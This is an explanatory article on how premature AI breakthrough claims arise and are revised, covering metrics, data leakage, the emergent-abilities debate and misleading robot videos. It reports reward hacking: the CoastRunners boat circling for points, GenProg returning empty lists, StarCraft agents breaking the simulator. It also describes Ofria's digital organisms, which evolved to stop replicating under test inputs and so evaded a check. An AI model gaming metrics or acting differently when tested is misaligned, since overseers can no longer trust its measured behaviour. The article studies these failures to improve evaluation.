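# Premature breakthrough claims in AI research and how stricter measurement revises them

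## How a breakthrough claim is made and later withdrawn

A premature breakthrough claim is a public report that an AI system has a new ability, made before anyone has checked whether a system could score well on the measurement without that ability. In October 2025, for example, OpenAI's vice president for science, Kevin Weil, announced on X that the company's GPT-5 model had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. GPT-5 had instead found existing answers on the internet, as Olson reported in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check* (2025), and the post was gone within days.

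A claim is premature if the measurements behind it were inadequate when it was announced, even if later systems can do what it described. Weil announced an ability on bad evidence, and within a year an AI system had that kind of ability. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports that on 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 preprints describing an internal model's results on 372 mathematical problems.

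### What a score measures

Researchers cannot measure an ability directly, so they need a metric, a rule that turns a system's behaviour into a number. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) borrows a term from social science and treats each capability of a language model as a "construct", a theoretical quantity, unlike a person's height. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, compare the metric to a map and the intended ability to the territory, and observe that experimenters often overestimate how well the two agree.

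To make a claim about an AI system's ability, researchers have to define the ability, choose a task to represent it, pick the test items, write the scoring code and word the conclusion. An error at any of these steps can affect the final result without being noticed. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of the standard tests (benchmarks) for language models, found that only 53.4% of them came with a justification for why they were valid measures of something important.

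The most common problem is degenerate behaviour, in which a system satisfies the metric without having the ability the metric was meant to measure. In one case from Lehman's collection, researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs tried GenProg, a program that repairs other programs by simulated evolution, on faulty sorting software. Their tests checked whether the output was in order. GenProg altered the software so that it always returned an empty list, which passed because it contained nothing out of order. Degenerate behaviour is called reward hacking when a system finds it while being trained, selected or prompted for a high score. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) retell the best-known example, in which an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners circled a lagoon, repeatedly hitting the same three targets. It scored on average 20 percent more than human players without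 having to finish the race. Dharna and colleagues connect such cases to Goodhart's law, the rule of thumb that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

The usual remedy is to harden the metric, which means changing it so that known ways of scoring well without the ability no longer count. A hardened sorting test, for example, would also require the output to contain every number in the input. Hardening may not block exploits that researchers don't yet know about. In a test based on the game StarCraft II, agents let enemy units regrow their shields in order to damage them again. After researchers closed this loophole, the agents broke the simulator itself.

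Even a strict metric, such as an all-or-nothing one that gives no credit for partly correct answers, is easy to pass for a system that has already seen the answers. Data leakage occurs when test answers, or information that gives them away, reach the system before or during the test, and it can account for an entire research finding. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) re-examined civil war prediction, a field where complex machine-learning models appeared to beat logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. Every paper claiming such superiority failed to reproduce because of leakage, and the complex models performed substantively no better than logistic regression.

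Logistic regression served there as the baseline, the simpler or earlier system against which researchers measure an improvement. A weak baseline makes a new system look better by comparison. Choosing a baseline is part of the unit choice, the wider decision about what researchers count (a word fragment, an answer, a task, a neuron) and the scale, period and baseline they use to report it.

Many of the most striking claims concern emergent abilities. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes this as the most widely used definition in the academic literature. People also use the word more loosely for abilities that appear in later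 systems, or later in training, without anyone training for them directly. Under either definition, the claim rests on comparing a low score with a high one, so it can depend on which metric is used.

### A robot that falls over

In this invented example, a claim goes wrong through the metric, behaviour that nobody watched and the unit. A team wants to build a walking robot, one metre tall with its torso at the top, and scores it on the torso's forward speed. The robot falls over, moving its torso 1 m forward in 0.5 s. The software calculates a speed of 2 m/s, faster than most people walk, and the team reports it.

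The robot's score is calculated correctly, but the metric gives falling forward the same credit as walking. A stricter version would count only forward movement between steps while the robot is upright, and this robot scores zero on it. The video shows the robot falling on its face, so watching it would have revealed the problem without a new metric.

The averaging period also inflates the speed. The robot moves one metre during a fall that lasts half a second, which gives 2 m/s. If the team averages over a 10 s trial instead, the same movement gives 0.1 m/s. This is a twentieth of the original claim, but it still looks like the speed of a robot that walks slowly. Someone has to watch the video or make the metric stricter to discover that the robot never walked.

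An all-or-nothing metric could have led to a bigger mistake. Suppose the team asks only whether the torso crosses a line one metre ahead. Robots of 70, 80 and 90 cm topple and fail, the one-metre robot topples and passes, and the team reports that walking emerges at a height of one metre. The hardened metric could lead to the opposite error. A robot that hopped along efficiently without ever taking a step would score zero, and a careless team could wrongly conclude that it couldn't move. Toppling has a real precedent in the simulated creatures that Karl Sims evolved in the 1990s, which grew tall and fell over to gain speed.

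### From surprising score to revised claim

Usually, a team announces a surprising score, outsiders check it, the metric changes, and the claim is revised. In the robot's case, the team sees 2 m/s and publishes, a reader asks for the video, other researchers rescore the trial counting only upright steps, and the team withdraws the claim. Interrupting this sequence takes the least effort before the announcement. Lehman and colleagues describe how Robert Feldt was evolving software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier and almost immediately got near-perfect solutions to a problem that should have been hard. Feldt distrusted them and traced them to a numerical overflow. The programs created forces so large that the simulator sometimes recorded them as zero.

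A breakthrough claim may be revised within a day or only after several years. OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 mathematics preprints in less than 24 hours because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction on which the other two depended. In 2021, Agarwal and colleagues re-evaluated more than 16 prominent publications on deep reinforcement learning (training neural networks by trial and error), some of them six years old. They concluded that many of the algorithms were not the improvements their inventors had claimed. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues cite that case in *Position* (2025), where they argue that machine-learning conferences need an official place for refutations. The largest conferences generally have no way to attach an erratum to a paper, and they cannot compel its authors to withdraw it. A claim can therefore remain in the proceedings even after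 an outside check has contradicted it.

Revisions come in three grades. A withdrawal takes back the claim ("the robot does not walk"), a correction changes its numbers ("0.1 m/s, not 2 m/s"), and a narrowing reduces its scope ("the robot can throw its torso forward by one metre once"). Journals use related terms, many of them from the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises publishers. According to Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines*, a small error that leaves the conclusions intact calls for a corrigendum, while clear evidence that findings are unreliable calls for retraction. Editors who have credible concerns but too little information to choose between the two can warn readers with an expression of concern, which Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more* describes as an early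 notice while an inquiry runs.

Narrowing has no notice of its own in this scheme, though it may be the fairest response when a result is sound and its framing too broad. Schaeffer and colleagues give an example in which a claim of coming failure was too sweeping. A paper in *Nature* and several conference papers promoted the view that generative models would degrade drastically as they trained on the output of earlier models. The experiments had trained each new model exclusively on its predecessor's output. With a mixture of real and synthetic data, later studies found little or no degradation. The original finding survives under its own assumption and loses most of its reach. (Several of the people making this argument also wrote the later studies, so they are judging a dispute in which they took part.)

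A wrong claim is not evidence of dishonesty. US rules for research with Public Health Service funding define misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism and expressly exclude honest error. The Office of Research Integrity's *Guidance on Honest Error* (2025) recommends that institutions distinguish the two by examining the original records, looking for a pattern across a researcher's other work and considering whether most of the errors pushed the data towards the hypothesis. The last check needs care with breakthrough claims, because honest errors can also favour the hypothesis if a team is more likely to look for a bug after a disappointing score than after an exciting one. Fraud has its own literature, and this section deals with honest errors.

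### What each kind of evidence can establish

Evidence about these errors comes from theory, observation, experiments, case reports, audits and trials, which answer different questions. Theory can show what a metric must do, or what a system cannot do. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) argues that a transformer, the network design behind most language models, needs a minimum number of layers to solve a certain retrieval problem at a given difficulty. If so, at least one ability has a real threshold, and not every sudden jump is a product of the metric. This result covers only one task, so it does not show how many of the reported jumps come from real thresholds.

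Researchers can watch the video of a run or read its transcript, the full record of what an AI agent wrote and did during a task. This shows what happened in that run, but seldom why. To find the cause, they need an experiment in which they change one thing and hold the rest fixed. In a study that Lehman and colleagues recount, simulated animals seemed to learn which foods were poisonous, although their neural networks ignored most of what the animals sensed. Food and poison had always alternated, so a network could succeed by reversing its last result. Randomising the order removed this shortcut.

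Both that study and the account of the CoastRunners boat are case reports. A good case report establishes that an error occurred and how, but not how often such errors occur. Lehman and colleagues chose their 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions as a collection of "greatest hits".

An audit measures how common errors are by counting them across a defined set of work. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) ran a checker built on GPT-5 over 2,500 papers from three leading AI venues. It flagged at least one mistake in 99.2% of the papers and a potentially substantive one in 23.8% to 36.0%, depending on the venue. The researchers examined 316 of the flags by hand and confirmed 263. These figures show how much error gets through peer review, but they do not measure how often breakthrough claims are false, since most of the mistakes were minor and a wrong formula may not affect a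 paper's main claim.

Ideally, a trial of a review method uses errors whose locations the experimenter already knows. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had a range of AI reviewers check them. The best caught 71 and the worst 30. Litvak did not count false alarms, and nobody knows how closely planted errors resemble authors' own mistakes, so the trial is better evidence of how the reviewers rank on these papers than of what they would catch elsewhere.

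Known cases are also a biased sample, because they exclude errors that nobody checked for. Kapoor and Narayanan compiled 329 affected papers across 17 fields, but only from fields where someone had looked for errors. In their own study of civil-war prediction, no reader could have found the errors from the papers alone. Well-known claims are probably overrepresented, since they attract more critics. Even an error that someone finds may be poorly documented. Schaeffer and colleagues mention a new optimiser, a procedure for adjusting a network during training, whose reported advantage came from a comparison with a badly tuned baseline. The researcher who discovered this thought the field would not value a publication about it and documented it only on Twitter.

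## How metrics and units can create a sudden ability

In 2022, Wei and colleagues, from Google and three other institutions, gathered dozens of cases in which language models seemed to gain an ability abruptly as they grew. They plotted scores against model size and against training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training). On the tasks they called emergent, models below a certain size did about as well as guessing, and larger ones did much better. A year later, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of these jumps came from the way researchers had scored the answers. Simple arithmetic shows how scoring can create a jump, but not that it created all of them, and later studies have found transitions that remain when the metric is changed.

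### The jumps reported in 2022

Many of the examples used few-shot prompting, in which a model sees a few solved problems and then a new one. On a test that mixed three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did substantially better.

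Wei and colleagues also called a prompting technique emergent if it helped only large models. Chain-of-thought prompting, which has a model write out intermediate steps before its answer, outperformed ordinary prompting only once models reached around 100 billion parameters.

"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" anticipated part of the later criticism, warning that exact match, which gives no credit for partly correct answers, could make gradual improvement on long answers look like emergence. To check, the paper measured cross-entropy loss on six tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. This loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct text, so it can improve while the model's answers are still wrong. On all six tasks, the loss improved even among small models whose scores were near chance.

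Wei and colleagues still thought the metric did not fully explain the jumps. They also appeared on multiple-choice tasks, which do not require a long answer to be exactly right, and under metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE, which give partial credit for overlapping words.

### How exact match turns gradual progress into a jump

A language model writes its answer as a series of tokens, which may be words, word fragments or digits. Suppose that a correct answer has L tokens and that the model gets each one right with probability p. Exact match requires all L to be right. If the tokens succeed or fail independently, the probability of a perfect answer is p multiplied by itself L times:

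exact match ≈ p^L

The expected number of wrong tokens is L(1 − p), which falls in a straight line as p rises. For an answer of ten tokens, the two measures give very different pictures of the same progress:

| Probability that each token is right | Exact match | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

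When p is 0.50, raising it by one percentage point adds about 0.02 points to exact match. When p is close to 0.99, the same increase adds about 9 points. Exact match rises continuously with p, but most of the rise comes when p is near 1.

Schaeffer and colleagues connect this to model size through scaling laws, the observation that a model's loss tends to fall smoothly as the model grows. If each token has a loss of ℓ, the probability p of getting a token right is e^(−ℓ), and the probability of an exact match on L tokens is about e^(−Lℓ). In an invented example, if the loss per token starts at 0.8 and halves with every tenfold increase in size, exact match on ten tokens goes from 0.03% to 1.8%, 13.5% and then 36.8%. On a graph, the first two models appear to lack the ability and the next two appear to have acquired it, although the loss halved each time.

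The independence assumption is false, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, so the formula's estimates can be far off. For ten-token answers with p = 0.90, it gives an exact-match score of 0.35. A model with the same average accuracy per token would score 0.90 if it got every token wrong in 10% of its answers and every token right in the rest, but zero if each answer contained exactly one wrong token.

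This matters for the dispute because errors might become more clustered as models grow. Suppose a small model makes one token error in every answer, while a larger model gets nine answers out of ten perfect and makes ten errors in the other. A metric that counts wrong tokens would show no difference between them. Counting wrong tokens can therefore hide a real jump in ability, just as exact match can create a false one. The formula is a good guide only if the pattern of errors stays roughly the same across model sizes, which only tests on real outputs can establish.

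### Three tests of the explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues first rescored the same outputs with a different metric. They asked four models from the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Under exact match, performance on answers of four or five digits jumped as model size increased. When they instead used token edit distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn each answer into the correct one, performance improved steadily with size. Exact-match accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as the answers got longer, as p^L predicts.

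Because the outputs stayed fixed, only the metric can explain the difference between the two graphs for these two tasks. The evidence that the underlying progress was smooth is weaker, since the two largest models differ in size by a factor of 26 and nobody tested a model between those sizes.

In the second test, Schaeffer and colleagues searched BIG-Bench results for jumps using an emergence score, which divides the range of a model family's results by the typical change from one model size to the next. Five models scoring 5, 15, 25, 35 and 45 would get an emergence score of 4, while five scoring 2, 3, 4, 5 and 45 would get 43. Of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics, at most five showed possible emergence on this measure. In a list of emergent abilities that Wei had labelled by hand, exact match and multiple-choice grade accounted for more than 92% of the cases. Multiple-choice grade gives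 full credit if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option.

If the jumps reflected changes in the models, they should have appeared under most reasonable metrics for the same task. However, the 92% figure would be weaker evidence that the metrics produced the jumps if these two metrics also accounted for most of the scores in the benchmark.

Schaeffer and colleagues also rescored LaMDA on multiple-choice tasks where it had shown emergence. They used the Brier score, which measures the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the correct answer, and the jumps disappeared again. This test extends the argument to questions that don't require long answers. On a question with two options, a model that raises its probability for the correct one from 0.30 to 0.49 still gets no credit under multiple-choice grading, but it gets full credit at 0.51.

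For the third test, they tried to create emergent abilities in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of abrupt transitions. They trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then rebuild it, and found that the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted only the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly. They got similar jumps when they had other networks classify several handwritten characters or digits and gave credit only if every one was right.

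The image experiments prove that a metric can produce a jump by itself, but not that this happened in any particular language model. The rescored GPT-3 answers are stronger evidence for that reason.

Wei and colleagues had offered partial-credit metrics as counterevidence, but these metrics can also jump when a model improves steadily. BLEU multiplies together scores for matching sequences of one to four words, so a perfect three-word answer can score zero because it contains no four-word sequence. In simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues, both BLEU and a version of ROUGE fell sharply when the error rate per token rose slightly.

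In all of these tests, the harsher metric produced the jump and the gentler one removed it. Making a metric stricter is different from hardening the test itself. A model that had memorised a set of addition problems would still get full marks under exact match. Using new numbers would harden the test, with or without partial credit.

### Small test sets and lucky runs

A small test set can make a weak ability look absent. In the table above, a model that gets half of its tokens right produces a perfect ten-token answer about 0.1% of the time. On a 100-item test, it has about a 90% chance (0.999^100) of getting every item wrong. It would then score zero, and a graph would show no difference between it and a model that could never succeed. With 1,000 items, the chance of a zero score is still 37%. It takes about 3,000 items to reduce that chance to 5%.

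When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more arithmetic problems, they found that every GPT-3 model they tested performed above chance, even under exact match. The smaller models had been improving all along, but the original tests were too coarse to detect it. The extra data contradict the claim that these models lacked the ability, though a model that adds correctly once in a thousand attempts is still useless as a calculator.

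Small test sets also add noise. The BIG-Bench task on logical arguments, one of those Wei and colleagues examined, has only 32 items, so a single answer moves the score by about 3 points. For a model that gets half of them right, the standard error is about 9 points, so a modest jump between two models could be luck.

Luck inflates a reported score more when researchers run many systems and report the best. Suppose that 20 systems are equally good and their measured scores vary with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, the highest will on average be 1.87 standard deviations, or about 3.7 points, above the mean. The best of five would be about 2.3 points above it, and the best of 100 about 5 points. If the researchers test the winner again, its expected score is the mean. If they instead compare its original score with a baseline that they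 ran only once, they can expect an improvement of about 3.7 points from selection alone.

Searching through many graphs can also make an ability look sudden. Schaeffer and colleagues estimate that BIG-Bench has about a million combinations of task, metric and model family, some of which might show a jump by chance. Their own figures (220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 families) give only 88,000. Even so, if one flat but noisy curve in a thousand looked like a breakthrough, searching 88,000 such curves would turn up about 88.

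Repeated training runs can also differ for reasons other than measurement noise. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small transformers with identical settings apart from the random seed, which determines a network's starting values and the order of its training data. Performance improved smoothly with size for some seeds and jumped suddenly for others, so a team that trained one model at each size could have reported either result.

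The scores fell into two clusters, one for runs that had learned the task and one for runs that had not, so the formula for the best of 20 doesn't apply here. If 10% of runs succeed, there is an 88% chance that at least one of 20 will. Because that run has learned something, it should score well again on new test items. It would be misleading, though, to report its score as typical of models of that size.

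### Axes, intervals and baselines

Graphs of emergence usually have a logarithmic horizontal axis, on which each equal step multiplies the model's size by the same factor. Suppose a score rises by one percentage point for every billion parameters. Models of 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters would score 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 100%. These points form a straight line on a linear axis, but on a logarithmic one they look almost flat and then rise steeply.

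The logarithmic axis can't explain every sudden jump. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, a blog post replying to critics, Wei redrew the arithmetic results on an ordinary axis and still found a spike between 7 and 13 billion parameters. Wei also defended the logarithmic axis because developers increase model sizes by multiples. Google's PaLM, for example, came in versions of 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. The choice is reasonable, but readers should know which axis a graph uses before they call a curve sudden.

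Long gaps between measurements can also make steady progress look sudden. If a system improves by 2 points a month, a team that tests it once a year sees a jump of 24 points. Model sizes leave similar gaps because nobody trains a version at every size between 62 and 540 billion parameters. Wei accepts that performance might look smooth if someone did. Researchers face the same choice of scale and period when they report time horizons, which express an AI agent's ability as the length of task it can complete.

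Researchers also choose which measure of scale to put on the horizontal axis. In the 2022 results, above-chance performance on MMLU appeared at 175 billion parameters for GPT-3 and at 70 billion for Chinchilla, a DeepMind model trained on far more text. Wei and colleagues also list 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which the 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance while two much larger models, LaMDA and GPT-3, did not. Saying that an ability "emerges at 175 billion parameters" therefore describes one family of models and how its developers trained it.

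The choice of baseline can make the same change look small or large. Guessing on a four-option exam gives 25%, so a model that goes from 30% to 35% can accurately be described as gaining 5 points, improving its score by a sixth, or doubling its margin over chance. When researchers compare a technique with an alternative, two smooth performance curves can create an apparent threshold where they cross. Researchers called chain-of-thought prompting emergent at the model size where it overtook ordinary prompting, but that size would have been different if this baseline had worked better.

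An average over many questions can hide changes that cancel out. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, sorted test questions by difficulty. With scale, performance on hard questions got worse and then better, while performance on easy questions improved, declined and then improved again. These opposing trends kept the overall score flat for a while, and it rose sharply once performance on the easy questions began to improve again.

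### The case for real transitions

Wei's main reply was that exact match often measures what people want. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and an answer of 37 isn't much more useful to them than −2.591, even though it is closer. Wei also thought that any rule for giving partial credit here would be arbitrary. This is a good defence of exact match as a measure of usefulness, but it doesn't show that something abrupt happened inside the model, because the threshold for usefulness can lie anywhere on a smooth curve.

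The Windows on Theory blog post *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) uses an athlete learning to jump a one-metre hurdle to show how the choice of metric can make steady progress look sudden. The height of the athlete's jump grows steadily with training, while the probability of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. The post still rejects the view that all emergence is a mirage. Many real tasks, especially reasoning tasks, require a series of correct steps, and one mistake can ruin the rest. For such tasks, a measure that gives no partial credit describes how the system will perform in use.

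A more direct challenge is that some tasks still show the jump under a continuous metric, which can register any small improvement. Wei pointed to a BIG-Bench task in which models transliterate from the International Phonetic Alphabet. The cross-entropy loss on this task has a large kink, so changing the metric doesn't produce a smooth curve.

For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models on the same collection of text and plotted their scores against pretraining loss, the average error in predicting the next token. Models with the same loss performed alike, whatever their size. On eight of the 12 test sets, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four (MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of a set of mathematical word problems), scores stayed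 at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2.

For the two exams, Du and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous metric, the probability that the model gave to the correct option, and the turning point remained. The Brier score did improve before that point, but this doesn't by itself support Schaeffer and colleagues, because a model can improve its Brier score without learning any answers. On a four-option question, a model that puts all its confidence in a random option has an expected Brier score of 1.5 (lower is better), while a model that gives each option a probability of 25% scores 0.75. Before the turning point, the models in this study did no better than 0.75.

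A continuous metric can also mislead by showing gradual progress towards an ability when the model is only becoming less overconfident. This weakens the LaMDA test, because a smooth Brier curve alone can't distinguish growing ability from falling overconfidence. Wei and colleagues had seen a related pattern in 2022 on three multiple-choice tasks. The losses on correct and incorrect options fell together because larger models gave less extreme probabilities, and they diverged only at the scale where accuracy rose.

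The findings of Du and colleagues have limits. Past the turning point, scores rose gradually rather than jumping. The researchers scored the math problems only by exact match, so p^L could still explain the results on those two test sets. The figure of 2.2 also depends on the training text and on how the developers split it into tokens, so it isn't a universal threshold.

Zhao and colleagues found that abrupt changes can also come from differences between training runs. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. The runs fell into two clusters, one that failed and one that succeeded. As the models grew, the proportion of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common score jumped when the typical run moved into the successful cluster. The two clusters remained when the researchers replaced exact match with a continuous measure,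 the loss on the worst token in each answer. Because they had hundreds of runs, they could see that the probability of learning addition rose steadily, whereas a team with a single run at each size would have seen a sudden ability.

They also found a more definite threshold in the number of layers. No single-layer model solved the longer sums, however wide it was, and successful runs first appeared at three layers. This fits the theoretical argument that some tasks need a minimum number of layers. But most runs succeeded only at a much larger size, so a graph based on single runs would have put the threshold in the wrong place.

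Evidence from a single tiny model is harder to interpret. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) trained a network of 3.6 million parameters to write Shakespearean text one character at a time. They report an abrupt transition to coherent words that is visible on an ordinary axis of training steps but not in the loss. They argue that their measures avoid arbitrary cutoffs, but one measure counts correctly spelled words, and a five-letter word is correct only if all five characters are. This is a form of exact match, so the chance of spelling a word correctly is roughly p^L, where p is the accuracy per character and L is the word's length. That relationship could produce at least part of the transition.

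The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* finds that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps, but that other discontinuities persist, including the clusters of successful and failed runs. The evidence so far seems to support this view. The choice of metric best explains jumps on long answers scored by exact match, and is least able to explain jumps where the probability of the correct answer itself stays at chance and then starts to rise.

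### Sudden, predictable or real

Debates over emergence often conflate whether a change was sudden, whether anyone could have predicted it and whether the ability is real, though the answers can differ. GPT-3's progress in arithmetic was sudden under exact match and gradual under token edit distance, but under both metrics the largest model was much better at adding numbers than the smallest. Schaeffer and colleagues challenged how suddenly the ability appeared, not whether the largest model had it. By contrast, a robot that reaches the finishing line by falling across it cannot walk, whether or not its scores rise smoothly.

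To decide whether an ability is real, researchers have to look at what the successful systems are doing. Zhao and colleagues, for example, took a small version of Qwen2.5, an open language model, randomly reset its upper layer 80 times, and retrained it each time on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mixture, the runs split into two clusters, one scoring near 0% and the other 25% or more. The split remained when they used a continuous loss. Since guessing gives 25%, the main difference was that the higher-scoring models had learned to answer in multiple-choice format. Some of these models had also recovered some knowledge, but reporting the jump as a sudden gain in knowledge would have been mostly wrong.

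Havlík (2025) objects in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* that arguments about metrics and loss thresholds miss what emergence is. On this philosophical account, an ability is emergent if it arises from the interaction of many simple parts, none of which has it alone. An ability could meet that definition and still develop gradually and predictably. Researchers who use the word in this sense are making a different claim from Wei and colleagues, and evidence about how sharply performance rises can't settle it.

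Defenders of emergence have their strongest case on prediction, because fitting a smooth curve to known results doesn't show that anyone could have forecast them. Wei wrote in 2023 that there was no substantial evidence that smooth metrics could predict exact-match or multiple-choice scores. According to Wei, developers could predict GPT-4's loss on some tests from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute, but couldn't predict other behaviours even from models trained with half as much. Wu and Lo have since proposed a method that uses the separate trends on easy and hard questions to estimate where performance will start to rise sharply. Windows on Theory notes that emergence and grokking are harder to forecast when nobody knows how to divide a task into simpler steps, because researchers then have no component scores to extrapolate.

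A flat curve can also lead to a false claim of inability. On Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given one example. Its developers suggested that the network's design or training objective might be the cause. Google later got above-chance results from PaLM at 540 billion parameters without the changes they had proposed. GPT-3's score was accurate, but the flat curve was weak evidence of how a larger model of the same general design would perform.

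The opposite mistake is to assume that a smooth curve guarantees advance warning of new abilities. Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), an article about the preprint by Schaeffer and colleagues, told readers not to worry about stumbling onto artificial general intelligence and quoted Schaeffer as saying that "we should be able to see it coming". The published paper is much more cautious. It says that some reported abilities appear to be mirages and that language models might still have emergent ones. Its evidence comes from rescoring existing models, and it doesn't forecast what a model that hasn't been trained yet could do.

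## What videos of simulated creatures and robots reveal

Watching a simulated creature or a robot often shows at once that its score is misleading. Several researchers in the collection by Lehman and colleagues found misleading scores this way when they looked at the creatures behind their best results. Videos are less useful for learning why a system behaves as it does or how often it succeeds, and a well-chosen clip can also lead to a false claim.

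### The creatures that didn't jump

Peter Krcah wanted to evolve simulated creatures that could jump as high as possible. His program scored each creature and bred from the best. His first metric was the highest point that the creature's centre of gravity reached during the test. This mostly worked, producing creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm off the ground, but occasionally the program produced a tall tower that stood still. The tower scored well because its centre of gravity started high and the metric didn't subtract the starting height.

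The replacement metric was supposed to ignore how tall a creature was. The program identified the block closest to the ground at the start, then recorded how high that block rose. A motionless tower now gained nothing from its height, because its lowest block stayed where it was. But some of the new creatures were also extremely tall, and they scored nearly ten times better than the earlier jumpers.

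Krcah found out why by watching the creatures. Each had a few large blocks on top of a long, thin pole. It kicked the bottom of the pole off the ground and fell head first, which swung the bottom block, the one the program was tracking, up into the air. The creature had somersaulted without jumping, and a longer pole would lift that block higher.

Krcah had changed the metric to prevent the one exploit that had already appeared. Tracking whichever part of the body was lowest at each moment would have given the somersaulting creature much less credit, since its head was near the ground while its foot was in the air. The tenfold improvement was a good reason to be suspicious, but no one could tell from the number what the creature was doing. Karl Sims had a similar problem with the toppling creatures mentioned earlier, and solved it by giving each one time to fall over before measuring its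 speed.

### Movement that breaks the rules

Sometimes simulated robots score well on a sound metric by exploiting an error in the simulator. Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots made of small cells. Their simulator calculated movement in steps, and to save computing time it used longer steps for robots with fewer cells. The robots evolved to have only a few cells, which made the steps so long that a robot's bottom cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected the collision. The simulator then pushed the cells out with an upward force. Robots that kept doing this vibrated and drifted swiftly across the ground, using energy created by the simulation error.

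These robots did move quickly inside the simulator, so a stricter measure of speed wouldn't have exposed the problem. The researchers had to repair the physics by raising the minimum size, changing how the simulator chose its time steps and adding damping where robots touched the ground. Sims had earlier found creatures that swam impossibly fast by twitching small body parts, which exploited errors in how the simulator calculated rapid motion. After Sims fixed this and a collision bug, the creatures evolved many ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics. The spurious first results therefore didn't show that simulated evolution was unable to produce swimming or jumping.

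Video exposes some failures in machine learning just as effectively. The CoastRunners boat, trained by reinforcement learning, scored well, but any viewer can see that it isn't racing. *What Training Robot Policies Taught Me About Emergent Capabilities and Control*, a blog post by an engineering student at the University of Toronto, describes a team's six weeks of training a humanoid robot to do household tasks by imitation. The team trained a policy, the network that chooses the robot's movements, to predict what the robot did next in recorded demonstrations. The policy's error was very low on demonstrations held back from training, but when the team ran it, the robot jittered in place and occasionally jerked violently.

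The policy had learned to use the robot's joint positions to continue whatever movement was under way. This predicts a recording well but is useless for getting a robot to start moving from a standstill. To address this, the team hid the joint positions for part of the training (initially 60% of the time), so that the policy had to rely on the cameras. Removing a degenerate behaviour doesn't guarantee the intended ability, and the finished system still scored only 1.78% in the Stanford competition the team had entered.

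### What watching can't explain

Some degenerate behaviour looks exactly like the intended behaviour. In the poisonous-food study described earlier, the simulated animals ate the food and left the poison, so a video would have supported the false conclusion that they had learned to tell the two apart.

A recording of a test can also differ from what happens elsewhere. Lehman and colleagues recount an experiment in which Charles Ofria tried to stop digital organisms from evolving faster replication. Whenever an organism mutated, the system measured its replication rate in an isolated test environment and eliminated the organism if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates in the main population rose anyway. The test always used the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received them, so anyone watching the test would not have seen them replicate.

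Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the main environment, which helped but didn't solve the problem. Some organisms now performed the tasks that sped up their replication, but only part of the time. One that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test. Ofria finally stopped them by tracking replication rates in the main environment and comparing each organism with its ancestors.

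A video that clearly shows a failure may not reveal its cause. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, Toyota Research Institute's LBM team (2025) tested policies that had first trained on hundreds of tasks and then specialised in one. On a simulated task that involved turning a cup upside down, the specialised policy succeeded only 33.5% of the time. In 89 of its 200 runs, the robot never left its starting position. The freezing disappeared when the researchers changed the lighting, textures and camera positions, so the policy was not generally unable to start the task. On another task with a poor score, they found no consistent pattern of failure in the robot's behaviour.

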